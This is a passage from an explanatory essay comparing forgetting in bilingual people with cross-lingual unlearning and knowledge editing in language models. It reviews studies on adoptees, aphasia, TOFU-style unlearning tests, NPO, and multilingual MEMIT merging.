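- *A weak route*: the memory is intact and nothing is holding it back, but the connection to it from this starting point has weakened through lack of use.

Language-dependent memory could be a mild case of a weak route. For language models, "suppression" refers to both inhibition and weak routes, because the information remains in both cases.

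Someone who cannot name the squirrel gives the same silence in all three cases, so researchers need other tests. Roughly, they would expect these results:

| Test | Loss | Inhibition | Weak route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a new cue, such as a word that rhymes with *sincap* | No help | Little help | Helps |
| Ask the person to pick out *sincap* from a list | Guesses | Slow or unreliable | Usually succeeds |
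| Teach the word again | As slow as a new word | Faster than a new word | Faster than a new word |

Faster relearning, called *savings*, shows that something survived, but not whether inhibition or a weak route to the memory caused the forgetting. The whole memory need not have survived, because a fragment might be enough to speed up learning.

The evidence mostly suggests that forgotten words from a foreign language learned later in life remain in memory. *Bridging the Gap Between Second Language Acquisition Research and Memory Science* (Mickan, McQueen and Lemhöfer, 2019) reviews studies in which people relearned seemingly forgotten words faster than they learned new ones. People also lose the ability to produce a word before the ability to recognize it. Recognition tests often found little or no forgetting after years without practice, while recall tests found forgetting within the first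 year.

### Does speaking one language inhibit the other?

Recalling one thing can make a related thing harder to recall. In a typical experiment, people study pairs such as *fruit–apple*, *fruit–banana* and *furniture–table*, then practice only *fruit–banana*. Later they recall *apple* less well than *table*, although they practiced neither. A common explanation is that they had to inhibit *apple* to retrieve *banana*.

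Two translations might compete in the same way. In *Inhibiting Your Native Language* (Levy, McVeigh and colleagues, 2007), native English speakers who were learning Spanish repeatedly named objects in Spanish. The researchers then tested how easily the learners could retrieve the English names, using an independent probe, which is a cue that played no part in the practice. For a drawing of a snake, the probe could be a word that rhymes with *snake*. Showing the objects again would have been a poor test because the Spanish names might have come to mind first.

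The English words were harder to retrieve even with these cues. Levy and colleagues concluded that speaking Spanish had inhibited the sounds of the English words but not the concepts behind them. If so, people who live abroad may become less fluent in their first language partly because they keep inhibiting it.

Runnqvist and Costa (2011), in *Is retrieval-induced forgetting behind the bilingual disadvantage in word production?*, repeated the experiment with several groups and found the opposite. Participants saw drawings labeled in their weaker language, then named three-quarters of them in either that language or their first. They then tried to recall the first-language words for all the drawings, using rhymes as cues. They recalled a word better if they had named its drawing in the weaker language than if they had not named it. Perhaps naming a drawing in either language brings its meaning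 to mind, which makes the word in the other language easier to find.

It is unclear whether speaking a second language inhibits the first, because two experiments point in opposite directions. There is better evidence that other languages interfere with words people have only just learned. Mickan and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dutch speakers learned some Spanish words and, a day later, recalled the Dutch or English equivalents of half of them. Twenty minutes after that, they remembered those Spanish words less well than the others, and a week later they were still slower to produce them. English, also a foreign language for them, interfered more than Dutch. But this need not be inhibition, since the Dutch or English word could have come to mind first and blocked the Spanish one.

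### Languages lost in childhood

Children adopted from abroad often stop hearing their first language overnight. Pallier, Dehaene and colleagues (2003), in *Brain imaging of language plasticity in adopted adults*, tested adults who had been born in Korea, grown up in French families and kept no conscious memory of Korean. Most had been at least three when they left, so they must once have spoken it. They did no better on tests of Korean than French people who had never been exposed to it. Brain scans showed no difference between their response to Korean sentences and their response to languages they had never known.

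This looks like loss, but Pallier and colleagues did not try to teach the adoptees Korean again. Bowers, Mattys and Gage (2009), in *Preserved implicit knowledge of a forgotten childhood language*, tried retraining native English speakers who had known Hindi or Zulu as children and remembered nothing of it. Those under 40 relearned sound differences that English speakers find hard to hear. People of a similar age with no childhood exposure did not learn them, and neither did those over 40 who had once known the language.

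A larger study found the same kind of savings for Korean, which has three sounds similar to an English *t* that distinguish the words for "daughter", "moon" and "mask". Choi, Cutler and Broersma (2017), in *Early development of abstract language knowledge*, trained 29 Korean adoptees in the Netherlands and 29 other Dutch speakers to tell these sounds apart, in 13 sessions over 10 to 12 days. Both groups were equally poor at it beforehand, but the adoptees improved faster, most noticeably in the first half of the training. Their pronunciation of the sounds also improved more, although the training involved only listening.

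About half of these adoptees had left Korea before they were six months old, too young to have spoken any words. This group benefited as much as those who had left after 17 months. On a test of Korean words that children know, the adoptees averaged 46 per cent and the other Dutch speakers 48. The adoptees seem to have kept knowledge of the sounds of Korean rather than its vocabulary. They might still have relearned Korean words faster, but the training used made-up words and so could not show this.

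Retraining does not fully explain the conflict, because two other studies found traces of a lost language without it. Pierce, Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Mapping the unconscious maintenance of a lost first language*, scanned girls whom French-speaking families had adopted from China. *Past experience shapes ongoing neural patterns for language* (2015), which used the same participants, lists 21 adoptees, 12 Chinese–French bilinguals and 10 girls who spoke only French. The adoptees had moved at an average age of about 13 months. When they compared Chinese tones, the pitch patterns that distinguish words, a region of their left temporal lobe responded much as it did in the bilinguals. The girls never exposed to Chinese showed a different pattern of activity.

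In the other study, *Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees*, Norrman, Bylund and Thierry (2021) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 19 young adult adoptees who had moved from China to Sweden at an average age of 18 months. Participants watched a silent film while hearing one syllable repeated, with an occasional different syllable. The adoptees' brains responded more strongly to a change in Chinese tone than to a change in Swedish vowel. Chinese speakers showed the same pattern, but Swedish speakers did not.

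The studies most likely disagree because the researchers played people different material. Pallier and colleagues used whole Korean sentences, and someone may retain a few sound distinctions without following or even recognizing a sentence. Age at adoption is a less likely explanation, because Pallier and colleagues' participants were older when they left than most participants in the other studies and had heard more of their first language. Time since exposure may also matter, because Bowers and colleagues found no savings in people over 40.

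Norrman and colleagues go further and propose that the adoptees' brains inhibit the old sounds. When the tone changed, only the adoptees had increased activity in a faster brain rhythm, at around 10 cycles per second, which the researchers associate with inhibition. This evidence is indirect, and confirming the proposal would require showing that the adoptees hear the tones better when the inhibition is reduced. Until then, the sounds could just as well be intact but seldom used.

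### When brain damage affects one language more

*Aphasia* is a loss of language ability caused by brain damage, most often a stroke. Bilingual people with aphasia often recover both languages to a similar degree, but some recover one much better than the other, or only one. In rare cases, the language a person can speak switches back and forth over days or weeks. These cases are hard to explain as the loss of a language, because a language that returns was still stored while the person couldn't speak it.

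A lasting difference between the languages is harder to interpret. Ibrahim (2009), in *Selective deficit of second language*, describes M.H., a biology teacher in Israel who spoke Arabic from birth and learned Hebrew from the fourth grade. M.H. studied at a Hebrew-speaking university and, according to his brother, spoke Hebrew very well. At 41, an infection and a hemorrhage damaged the left temporal lobe of his brain. His scores on a standard aphasia test, each out of 10, were:

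| | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 8 | 4 |
| Comprehension | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Repetition | 10 | 8 |
| Naming | 7 | 3 |

After three months of intensive therapy in both languages, M.H. improved more in Arabic, and his naming in Hebrew did not improve. Ibrahim concludes that the damage affected words rather than meanings, and that the brain organizes the words of the two languages differently.

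But M.H. also had trouble in Arabic, so the deficit was selective only in degree, and damage to something both languages share could have caused it. Michel Paradis's *activation threshold hypothesis*, which Mickan and colleagues discuss, shows how. In this account, a person can produce a word only if its activation exceeds a threshold. Using the word lowers the threshold, and disuse or inhibition raises it. In a made-up example, M.H. tries to name a picture:

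| | Activation from the picture | Arabic threshold | Hebrew threshold | Can name it in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the damage | 10 | 4 | 7 | Both languages |
| Damage weakens the activation | 6 | 4 | 7 | Arabic only |
| Damage leads to too much inhibition of Hebrew | 10 | 4 | 11 | Arabic only |

In the last two rows, M.H. still has the Hebrew word. In the second row, the route to it has become too weak, and in the third, his brain no longer controls his languages properly.

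Some evidence suggests a problem with control. Calabria, Grunden and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Processing in Bilingual Aphasia*, studied 11 Catalan–Spanish bilinguals with aphasia and 13 healthy people. Participants named pictures that were either mixed or grouped by category, much as in Kroll and Stewart's experiments. When participants used their weaker language, competition between related words in the grouped pictures affected those with aphasia more than the healthy group. In that language only, the size of the effect was related to their speed on a separate test of dealing with conflicting information. Calabria and colleagues suggest that the brain may inhibit the weaker language too much. But the correlation is tentative with only 11 patients, and weaker connections between words and meanings could also make that language more vulnerable.

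Surgeons sometimes keep patients awake during brain surgery and apply a small current to one spot at a time while the patient names pictures. If naming fails, they know the spot is important for naming. Martín-Fernández, Gabarrós and Fernandez-Coello (2022), in *Intraoperative Brain Mapping in Multilingual Patients*, describe a study of 22 bilinguals. Most commonly, a patient had some spots that affected one language and others that affected both, but 40 per cent of the patients had no shared spots. The paper also cites a review of 28 studies, all of which found some spots specific to one language and 82 per cent of which found shared spots.

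So a small injury could directly disrupt naming in Hebrew but not in Arabic, even if language control is intact. This would not mean that Hebrew has its own store of meanings, because the injured area may be part of the route from a shared meaning to the Hebrew word.

### When meanings are damaged

*Semantic dementia* is a degenerative disease in which people lose their knowledge of what words and things mean. Calabria and colleagues contrast it with aphasia after a stroke, in which patients usually still have the knowledge but have difficulty using it. If bilinguals have one conceptual store shared by both languages, someone with semantic dementia who no longer knows what a camel is should fail on the word in both languages, and should also fail to match a picture of a camel to a desert.

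The bilingual evidence comes from a few patients. Calabria and colleagues describe two Catalan–Spanish bilinguals with degenerative brain disease, though not necessarily semantic dementia. One, JPG, had more trouble naming verbs than nouns in both languages. The other, JFF, had lost some knowledge of meanings, which affected translation similarly in both directions. These results fit a single store shared by both languages, but they are not conclusive, because a disease that spreads through the brain could also damage two stores at once. The evidence would be stronger if repeated tests showed the same individual concepts failing in both languages while similar concepts survived in both.

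A third patient, SN, had aphasia, but an English word still made a related Spanish word easier for SN to process. SN's knowledge of meanings therefore seems to have survived the damage to speech and to have been available to both languages.

Therapy in one language may not help the other, even if the two share meanings. In one study that Calabria and colleagues review, four bilingual people with aphasia practiced naming in one language, using information about each word's meaning. Only one improved in the unpracticed language. This resembles an edit to a language model that is made in English and doesn't change its answers in Hindi. Neither result shows that the two languages store meanings separately. The patients may have strengthened only the connection between shared meanings and words in the practiced language, which would not help them find words in the other.

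Nearly all of these studies concern words and speech sounds. Semantic dementia comes closer to facts, since knowing what a camel is includes knowing things about camels, but none of the studies described here tested whether a patient had lost an isolated fact, such as a novelist's birthplace, in one language and kept it in the other. No one tried to remove a single chosen item either, so these cases have no counterpart to a forget set chosen in advance or a retain set that has to survive. Adoption, strokes and dementia affect thousands of words at once. Levy and colleagues' participants practiced with particular objects, but they were trying to learn Spanish names, not to forget English ones.

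## Removing a fact in one language and asking in another

Suppose a model has learned facts about 200 novelists, and one of them, Elena Marsh, asks the company running it to remove the facts about her. Those facts are the forget set, and the facts about the other 199 novelists are the retain set. If the company uses only English examples to remove the facts about Marsh, the model may still give her birthplace when asked in Turkish.

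### What the training rewards

Most unlearning methods train the model further with a *loss*, a number that training tries to make as small as possible. It has two parts:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The retain loss is low when the model still answers questions about the other novelists as it did before, and λ sets how much this counts. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss:

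- *Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training, so each step makes the right answer less likely. With a retain loss added, researchers call it *gradient difference*.
- *Negative preference optimization* (NPO) also makes the right answer less likely, but pushes less hard as the answer's probability falls below that in a fixed reference model.
- *Preference training* gives the model pairs of answers and rewards it for preferring "I don't know" to "Vienna".

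The strength of NPO's push, relative to that of gradient ascent, is

relative push = 2 × ratio^β ÷ (1 + ratio^β)

where the ratio is the answer's present probability divided by its probability in the reference model, and β is a setting. If β is 1 and the reference is the model before unlearning, NPO starts at full strength. By the time the answer is 100 times less likely, the push has fallen to about 2 per cent, while gradient ascent is still pushing at full strength.

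None of these losses depends on where the model stores the fact. Training can reduce all of them by making "Vienna" an unlikely answer, whether or not the model still stores the fact.

### Comparing with a model that never learned

Ideally, unlearning would produce the model the company would have had without training on text about Marsh. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should use "unlearning" only for this goal. They classify gradient ascent and NPO as output suppression, and "I don't know" training as refusal.

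Retraining a large model to check the result usually costs too much. The TOFU test avoids this problem because the model learns about its fictitious authors only in a short period of extra training. Researchers can repeat that training without the authors in the forget set and compare the two models. The comparison uses the *truth ratio*:

truth ratio = average probability of wrong answers ÷ probability of the right answer, reworded

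In a made-up example, three models complete a sentence about Marsh's birthplace:

| Model | Average for wrong cities | Vienna | Truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught about Marsh | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.025 |
| Never taught about her | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Pushed too far | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 1,000 |

A statistical test then compares the model's truth ratios for all the forget-set questions with those of the retrained model. Lizzo and Heck count a model as having forgotten if the test gives a p-value above 0.1, meaning it found no clear difference. The third model in the table would never answer "Vienna", but it would fail the test because it differs from the retrained model as much as the first model does.

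Many studies that use TOFU's questions leave out this comparison. Yoon and colleagues point out that these studies count any failure to give the right answer as forgetting, so a model that refuses every question about Marsh gets a perfect score.

### Varying the languages of teaching, removal and questioning

Xiang and colleagues separately varied the language in which the model learned about fictional authors, the language in which they removed facts about two of them, and the language in which they then asked about those two. They used their five-language version of TOFU, mainly with Qwen2.5-7B, and repeated each removal with five different pairs of authors. To remove facts, they trained the model to prefer refusals such as "I'm not certain about that". Their scores measure whether the model gives the right answer, not whether it resembles a model retrained without those facts.

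The table shows what happened when the questions were in the language of teaching:

| Taught and asked in | Score before | Removed in English | Removed in Chinese | Removed in German | Removed in Russian | Removed in Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
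| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

When the researchers taught and removed facts in English, the English score fell from 93 to 3. Removal worked about as well in the other four languages when the researchers taught, removed and asked about the facts in the same language.

The result for facts taught in Turkish and removed in English is more surprising. Before the removal, the model scored only 11 on English questions about these authors, so it was trained to stop giving English answers that it rarely gave. Its Turkish score still fell from 99 to 44.

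Xiang and colleagues suggest that an English question activates representations that Turkish questions also use, even when the model cannot produce the answer in English. As evidence, they report that removing a fact carried over better between languages where the model gained more from answering in the language in which it was taught the fact. The correlation was 0.50, so this gain accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

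The model may instead have learned to refuse whenever it saw one of the two authors' names. It could learn this without knowing any facts in English. Its Turkish score for the other authors fell by only 2 points, so the model did not become reluctant to answer in general. Some TOFU questions describe an author without giving the name, and separate results for those would help decide between the two explanations.

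Xiang and colleagues also conclude that removal carries over best from languages with plenty of training text, such as English and Chinese. The table supports this for English but not for Chinese. Removal in English lowered scores in the other four languages by an average of 27 points, compared with 14 for German and 8 for Chinese.

### What low starting scores hide

The table leaves out questions asked in a language other than the one the model was taught in, because those scores were only between 4 and 16 before the facts were removed. For example, when the model had learned about the authors in English, it scored 10 on questions in Turkish. Removing the facts in English lowered that score by 4 points, and could have lowered it by at most 10.

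Xiang and colleagues also taught the model about the authors in all five languages, so that every score started above 90:

| Removed in | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese | Asked in German | Asked in Russian | Asked in Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Score before removal* | *95* | *100* | *95* | *97* | *92* |
| English | −88 | −8 | −45 | −19 | −49 |
| Chinese | −11 | −90 | −13 | −18 | −13 |
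| German | −39 | −8 | −84 | −21 | −28 |
| Russian | −13 | −7 | −13 | −85 | −11 |
| Turkish | −32 | −5 | −30 | −11 | −87 |

Removal in English now lowers the Turkish score by 49 points instead of 4. It still lowers the Chinese score by only 8 points out of a possible 100, so removal does carry over poorly to Chinese.

A shared alphabet matters more than a shared language family. Among English, German and Turkish, which all use the Latin alphabet, removing a fact in one language lowered scores in the others by 28 to 49 points. For every other pair, the drop was 5 to 21 points. Removal in English affected Turkish far more than Russian, even though English is related to Russian and not to Turkish. This fits the idea that the model learned to refuse when certain names appeared, since names usually look the same in languages that share an alphabet.

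Removal carried over better between languages in a second model, Gemma2-9B. For facts taught in Turkish, removal in English lowered the Turkish score by 83 points, from 91, almost the same drop as removal in Turkish. For facts taught in English, removal in English lowered the German score from 86 to 13. But the researchers ran each Gemma experiment only once, and some scores rose by as much as 30 points after a removal, so individual figures are unreliable.

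### Which layers change

To see what the training had changed, Xiang and colleagues gave the model the same question before and after removal and compared the hidden states at the last token. The states were very similar for about the first two-thirds of the layers, though they changed somewhat more for Chinese, and differed sharply only in the later layers. In the early and middle layers, an English question and its translations also remained about as similar to each other as before. The researchers conclude that unlearning mostly affects how the model turns its knowledge into an answer. About 50 per cent of the removed knowledge could indeed be recovered in Qwen, and about 90 per cent in Gemma.

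The recovery is better evidence than the similarity of the states. Even unrelated questions produce fairly similar states in these models, so a small difference may matter. Fierro and colleagues found that a model gathers information about a subject at the subject's name, so the last token is not the only place to look.

Xiang and colleagues also report that the states did not return to those of the original Qwen model, before it learned about any of the authors. But they wouldn't return to those even if unlearning had succeeded, because the model should still know about the other 198 authors. The right comparison would have been with a model trained only on those 198.

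*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for how a model's hidden states can keep information that is mostly missing from its output. If the last part of the model becomes insensitive to a piece of information, the output can contain almost none of it, but the amount left in the hidden states depends only on the earlier part. This can happen when training mainly alters the last part. A method that also changes the earlier layers could remove more of the information.

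### Direction and script

Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, taught the model Aya-Expanse 8B about the TOFU authors in ten languages, then removed its knowledge of two of them in one language at a time. They report that removal mostly affected only the language it was done in, with all three methods they tried. For example, after removal in English, the model answered a question about which prize one author had won incorrectly in English but correctly (the Prix Goncourt) in French.

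The researchers divided the probability of the right answer after removal by its probability before. These probabilities are per token. Removing a fact in English gave a ratio of 0.38 in Russian. If every token of a ten-token answer became 0.38 times as likely, the whole answer would be about 16,000 times less likely. Removal may therefore have carried over between languages more than the ratios alone would indicate.

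The effect also depended on which language the fact was removed in. Removing a fact in Russian left a ratio of 0.20 in English, a stronger effect than removing it in English had in Russian. Removing a fact in Farsi left a ratio of 0.31 in Arabic, while removing it in Arabic had little effect in Farsi.

Some of this may be general damage to the model. After removal in French, the model answered the French question about the prize by repeating a garbled version of the author's name, and it also got the English answer wrong. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues measured damage by *perplexity*, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text. Average perplexity over ten languages rose by 0.55 after removal in English, 0.73 after Russian, 1.02 after French and 1.44 after Farsi. Removal in Russian or Farsi may affect other languages more because it harms the model more. But general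 damage cannot explain everything, since removal in Arabic raised perplexity by 1.14 and hardly affected the facts in Farsi.

Languages with similar grammar affected one another more, but the correlation was only 0.35 to 0.40, which accounts for 12 to 16 per cent of the variation. The researchers compared grammar and sounds, but not alphabets.

In a separate experiment, training the model in English to stop giving stereotyped answers about nationalities reduced such answers in all ten languages. This is a different task from removing a fact. The questions were multiple choice and the training rewarded the option "Unknown", so the model could have learned to choose that option in general.

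Lizzo and Heck separated the language of a question from its script. They used a multilingual version of TOFU from their earlier paper, *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), which includes Hindi both in its own script and in Latin letters. The table gives the p-values for Llama 3, where anything above 0.1 passes:

| Removed in | Asked in English | Asked in Spanish | Asked in Italian | Asked in Hindi, own script | Asked in Hindi, Latin letters |
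|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.197 | 0.249 | 0.040 | 0.174 |
| Hindi, own script | 0.002 | 0.00004 | 0.0000009 | 0.154 | 0.090 |

When the researchers removed the facts in English, the removal passed the test on Hindi questions written in Latin letters but failed on the same questions in Hindi script. Removal in Hindi script failed in every other language. Removal in Hindi written in Latin letters passed in English, with a score of 0.112. The script of the training examples can therefore determine whether removal reaches English.

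The difference between passing and failing is sometimes small. Before any removal, every p-value was below one in 100 billion, so on a logarithmic scale the failing 0.040 is much closer to the passing 0.174 than to its starting value. Lizzo and Heck tested only one method across languages, subtracting part of the model's weights, because it was the only one of seven to pass in English. Gradient ascent reduced the model's general ability to zero and made it even less like the retrained model than before, as measured by the test.

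### Too little removal and too much

Marsh wants her details removed in every language, but someone else might want a model to stop discussing an event in only one language, for legal or cultural reasons. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a test for both goals, called CLLPU, and tried six unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B in ten languages.

The test uses real facts about events after the model's release in July 2024. Each fact in the forget set has a close neighbor that the model should keep. For instance, facts about Hurricane Helene are matched with facts about Hurricane Milton, another Atlantic hurricane from the same year. The researchers taught the model both sets in all ten languages, then removed the forget set in one language at a time, using examples of neighboring facts in that language as the retain set.

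The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the expected answer exactly when the goal was removal in every language. The figures are averages over the ten removal languages:

| Model | Forget set, removal language | Forget set, other languages | Neighbors, removal language | Neighbors, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.1 | 70.1 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 7.4 | 7.4 | 70.1 | 70.1 |
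| Gradient ascent | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Gradient difference | 2.0 | 5.5 | 13.7 | 10.5 |
| NPO | 0.6 | 3.3 | 68.4 | 28.3 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 3.1 | 6.5 | 73.0 | 32.4 |

A model retrained without the facts still got 7.4 per cent of answers right. All six removal methods scored below that in the other languages, so on average they removed too much there. Shao and colleagues instead conclude that removal is too weak in other languages, because the model still gives more right answers there than in the removal language. The retrained model is a fairer standard than the removal language because it never learned the facts.

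Removal can be weak for particular pairs of languages. After removal in Bengali with gradient difference, English answers scored 0.519 for word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with an average of 0.208 for the retrained model. After removal in English, Bengali answers scored 0.009. A company that removed Marsh in Bengali and checked only the average for all languages could miss that users can still get information about her by asking in English.

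When the goal was to remove facts in one language only, every method removed too much. The model's accuracy on the questions in the other languages should have stayed at 75.6 per cent, but it fell to 11.6 per cent or lower.

NPO also made the model worse at recalling neighboring facts, mainly in the other languages. In the removal language, the model still answered 68.4 per cent of questions about facts like those on Hurricane Milton correctly, almost as many as before. In the other languages, the figure fell from 70.1 to 28.3. A likely reason is that the retain examples were all in the removal language, so the training did nothing to preserve the neighboring facts in the others. Xiang and colleagues saw almost no such damage, but they removed facts about only two of 200 authors, whereas Shao and colleagues removed half of the facts they had taught the model.

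General tests can miss damage to neighboring facts. In the experiments that removed facts in one language, gradient ascent lowered the model's accuracy on Belebele, a multilingual reading test, only from 80.9 to 78.7 per cent. But the share of neighboring facts the model got right in the removal language fell from 79.0 to 2.9 per cent.

Exact matching can also make the loss look larger than it is. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, taught Qwen2 about 40 invented people in five languages and removed some of them in English. The model then scored zero on questions in English, German, Korean and Russian because it answered nearly all of them in Chinese, sometimes correctly. Scores for people it was meant to remember fell to almost zero for the same reason. Llama 2, which learned mostly from English, did not switch languages.

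The same problem could affect the CLLPU scores. Shao and colleagues also used a cross-lingual measure of similarity in meaning, which gives a related but wrong answer about 0.5. For neighboring facts in other languages, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.70 after NPO. This loss is somewhat smaller than exact matching suggests, but still substantial.

### Removed or only suppressed

These tests cannot show whether a fact is gone. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) created models for which he already knew whether it was. He taught two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, the birthplaces of invented people in English, choosing from 12 cities. Some versions never learned about the people in the forget set, the group whose birthplaces were to be removed. He trained other versions to forget those people but kept the lower layers fixed, so the facts had to remain there.

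The models' answers hardly showed which models still contained the facts. As a test of this, the answers scored 0.51 to 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Relearning was a better test, scoring 0.65 to 0.80. When Kaleem retaught the models about half of the forgotten people, those that still contained the facts also improved more on the other half.

He then used NPO on all the layers. Simple classifiers could no longer find the cities in the hidden states, so the facts seemed to be gone. Yet these models relearned the facts faster than a model that had never learned them. Either some of the information had survived in a form the classifiers could not detect, or the earlier training had left something else that made relearning easier.

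The unlearned models also gave the right answer too little probability. In GPT-2, a model that had never learned about a person typically gave the right city a probability of about 0.0001. After NPO, the probability was far below one in a trillion. Part of this drop was general damage, because the probabilities also fell for people no version had learned about. But for the forgotten people, the right city became a further 3,000 to 22,000 times less likely. A model that had never been trained on facts about Marsh wouldn't be expected to rank Vienna so far below other cities.

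### How far this resembles inhibition

Unlearned facts in models resemble inhibited memories in people in two ways. The information often survives, and relearning is fast, as it was for the adults who had heard Hindi or Korean as children. Both also show a drop below a neutral baseline, which lack of use alone would not explain. In the *fruit–banana* experiments, people recalled *apple* less often than unrelated words, and an unlearned model gives the right city a lower probability than a model that never learned it.

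But inhibition is supposed to happen in the brain while a person is speaking, and to ease when the competition between words ends. In a model, training makes the whole change beforehand. When someone asks about Marsh, the model uses the same fixed weights as for any other question, and these now give "Vienna" a low score. It doesn't need a separate process to detect "Vienna" and block it. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes small networks trained to stop reporting one feature of their input while the part that represents the features stayed fixed. Changing only the output part was enough. So "suppressed" fairly describes the result in a model, but it doesn't imply a control process.

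The comparison also poorly predicts how models respond to new cues. An inhibited memory should stay hard to reach even with a new cue, such as Levy and colleagues' rhymes. In Llama 3, facts that counted as forgotten when tested in English did not count as forgotten in Hindi script, which looks more like a weak link between some questions and the fact than an inhibited memory. But removing facts in English also eliminated more than half of Qwen's Turkish answers, so the effect extends beyond the questions used in training. How far it spreads seems to depend on the method, the examples and the script, none of which has a clear counterpart in the theory of inhibition.

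The comparison shouldn't be taken literally, because when a model's weights stay the same, it makes no sense to expect a removed fact to come back by itself or to look for a control system to strengthen. The relearning test is more useful. After removing several novelists in English, the company could take a copy of the model, teach it about half of them again, and ask about the rest in both Turkish and English. If those answers appear sooner than in a model that never learned about the novelists, the removal was probably incomplete.

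## Remedies: more languages, shared directions, or earlier intervention

Correcting or removing Marsh's birthplace in English often leaves the old answer within reach of a Turkish question. The best remedy depends on how the model holds the fact, and the comparisons with human memory suggest three possibilities:

| How the model holds the fact | What to change | Expected effect on a language left out |
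|---|---|---|
| One store for all languages | The fact, once, in the middle layers | The same as in the other languages |
| A separate store for each language | Each language's copy | None |
| A shared geometry that each language reads out differently | The shared part and each language's route to it | Partial |

The last column matters in practice because nobody can include every language.

Experiments on people cannot show which remedy works, because no one has changed specific connections in a bilingual person's brain and then asked about the affected fact in both languages. The nearest equivalent is telling someone who believes Marsh was born in Vienna that the birthplace was Graz, but that person learns something new and usually remembers the old belief. Human findings can suggest what to try, but they can't be used to predict which weights to change, by how much, or what else the change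 will damage.

### Editing in twelve languages at once

Repeating an edit in every language sounds simple, but the edits can interfere with one another. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, edited 700 facts in 12 languages, including Turkish. They calculated a weight change for each language and then tried several ways of combining the 12 changes. Their score averages a model's accuracy on four kinds of question: the edited question, a paraphrase, an unrelated question, and one that takes a step of reasoning from the new fact. These are the scores for MEMIT edits to Llama-3.1-8B:

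| Method | English | Turkish | Average of 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate each change separately, then add them | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Calculate each change separately, then average them | 47.7 | 43.6 | 46.2 |
| Allow for all 12 languages' keys, then add | 66.4 | 56.9 | 59.6 |
| Allow for all 12 languages' keys, then average | 39.7 | 36.9 | 39.2 |
| *Edit and test one language at a time* | *70.4* | *61.6* | *63.9* |

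Adding the separate changes for each language ruined the model, which then failed even the unrelated questions. To see why, suppose that Marsh's name produces the same key in all 12 languages, and the layer's output for that key has to move by 1. Each language's change moves it by 1, so adding them moves it by 12. Averaging the changes would solve that problem, but if the 12 keys had nothing in common, it would move each output by only a twelfth of the right amount.

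Real keys partly overlap. The third method accounts for this because, at any one layer, it gives the same result as a single MEMIT edit covering all 8,400 requests. The fourth method makes only a twelfth of that change, so its score of 39.2 is probably close to the unedited model's. If so, editing all the languages together achieves roughly four-fifths of the gain from editing each one alone.

The collapse in the first row is evidence against fully separate stores, since changes to separate stores should add up harmlessly. Small overlaps between weight changes can accumulate over 12 languages and 700 facts, even though Hu and colleagues found Chinese and English changes to be almost at right angles, which suggests that adding them would be safe. The overlap need not come from shared facts, because the keys for any two names may have something in common.

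Joint editing also worked less well in another model, Qwen2.5-7B, where with AlphaEdit it scored 39.9 in Turkish, compared with 65.4 for editing Turkish alone. Lee and colleagues tested only the twelve languages they had edited, so their results do not show how joint editing affects other languages.

Corrections can also stay outside the weights. In *Editing Across Languages*, a survey of multilingual editing, Durrani, Mousi and Dalvi (2025) report the best overall balance for X-KDE. This method uses parallel examples to train a model to apply an English correction, given with the question, when the question is in another language. Putting the correction in the prompt without this training also worked reasonably well across 53 languages. This fits Goldman and colleagues' finding that Gemini could answer questions in one language from a passage in another.

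Neither approach helps much with removing Marsh's details, which would remain in the weights. Systems that look up corrections can also miss the right one, and ReMaKE, one such system, often had a success rate below 50%. Durrani and colleagues found no method that carried edits reliably between all pairs of languages.

### Choosing the languages for removal

Choi, Min and Choo (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, developed an early method called LingTea, which removes information in many languages at once. It picks a language at random for each training example, so the training takes about as long as removal in one language. The retain loss also adapts to how well the original model handles the text:

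retain loss = κ × difference from the original model + (1 − κ) × ordinary training loss

Here κ is the original model's confidence in the text. The new model imitates the original when κ is high and learns more from the text itself when κ is low, as it often is in a language with little training text.

In one test, LingTea made the model BLOOM-3B worse at predicting 32 chosen sentences in ten languages. In English, the share of tokens it predicted correctly fell from 35.8 to 17.8 per cent. But the original model had predicted unrelated sentences about equally well (36.6 per cent), so there is no sign that it had memorized the 32 sentences. LingTea lowered its accuracy on them well below the normal level for unfamiliar text, much as NPO did with the correct cities in Kaleem's experiments.

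A more informative test used real facts. BLOOM-3B's accuracy on the chosen facts fell from 50.0 to 19.8 per cent in English, while its accuracy on other facts stayed at about 47 per cent. In a smaller model, XGLM-564M, English accuracy fell only from 28.1 to 25.0 per cent. All the test languages were also training languages, so this study also does not show what happens in other languages.

Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn*, did test other languages. They took 100 news stories and invented a false claim for each. They then trained versions of Llama-3-8B on accurate articles in English and on articles containing the false claims in one of nine languages. Afterwards they used gradient difference to remove the claims. When the claims had been in English, removal in English eliminated 94 per cent of the false answers, whatever the language of the question. When the claims had been in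 another language, the source of the removal examples mattered a great deal:

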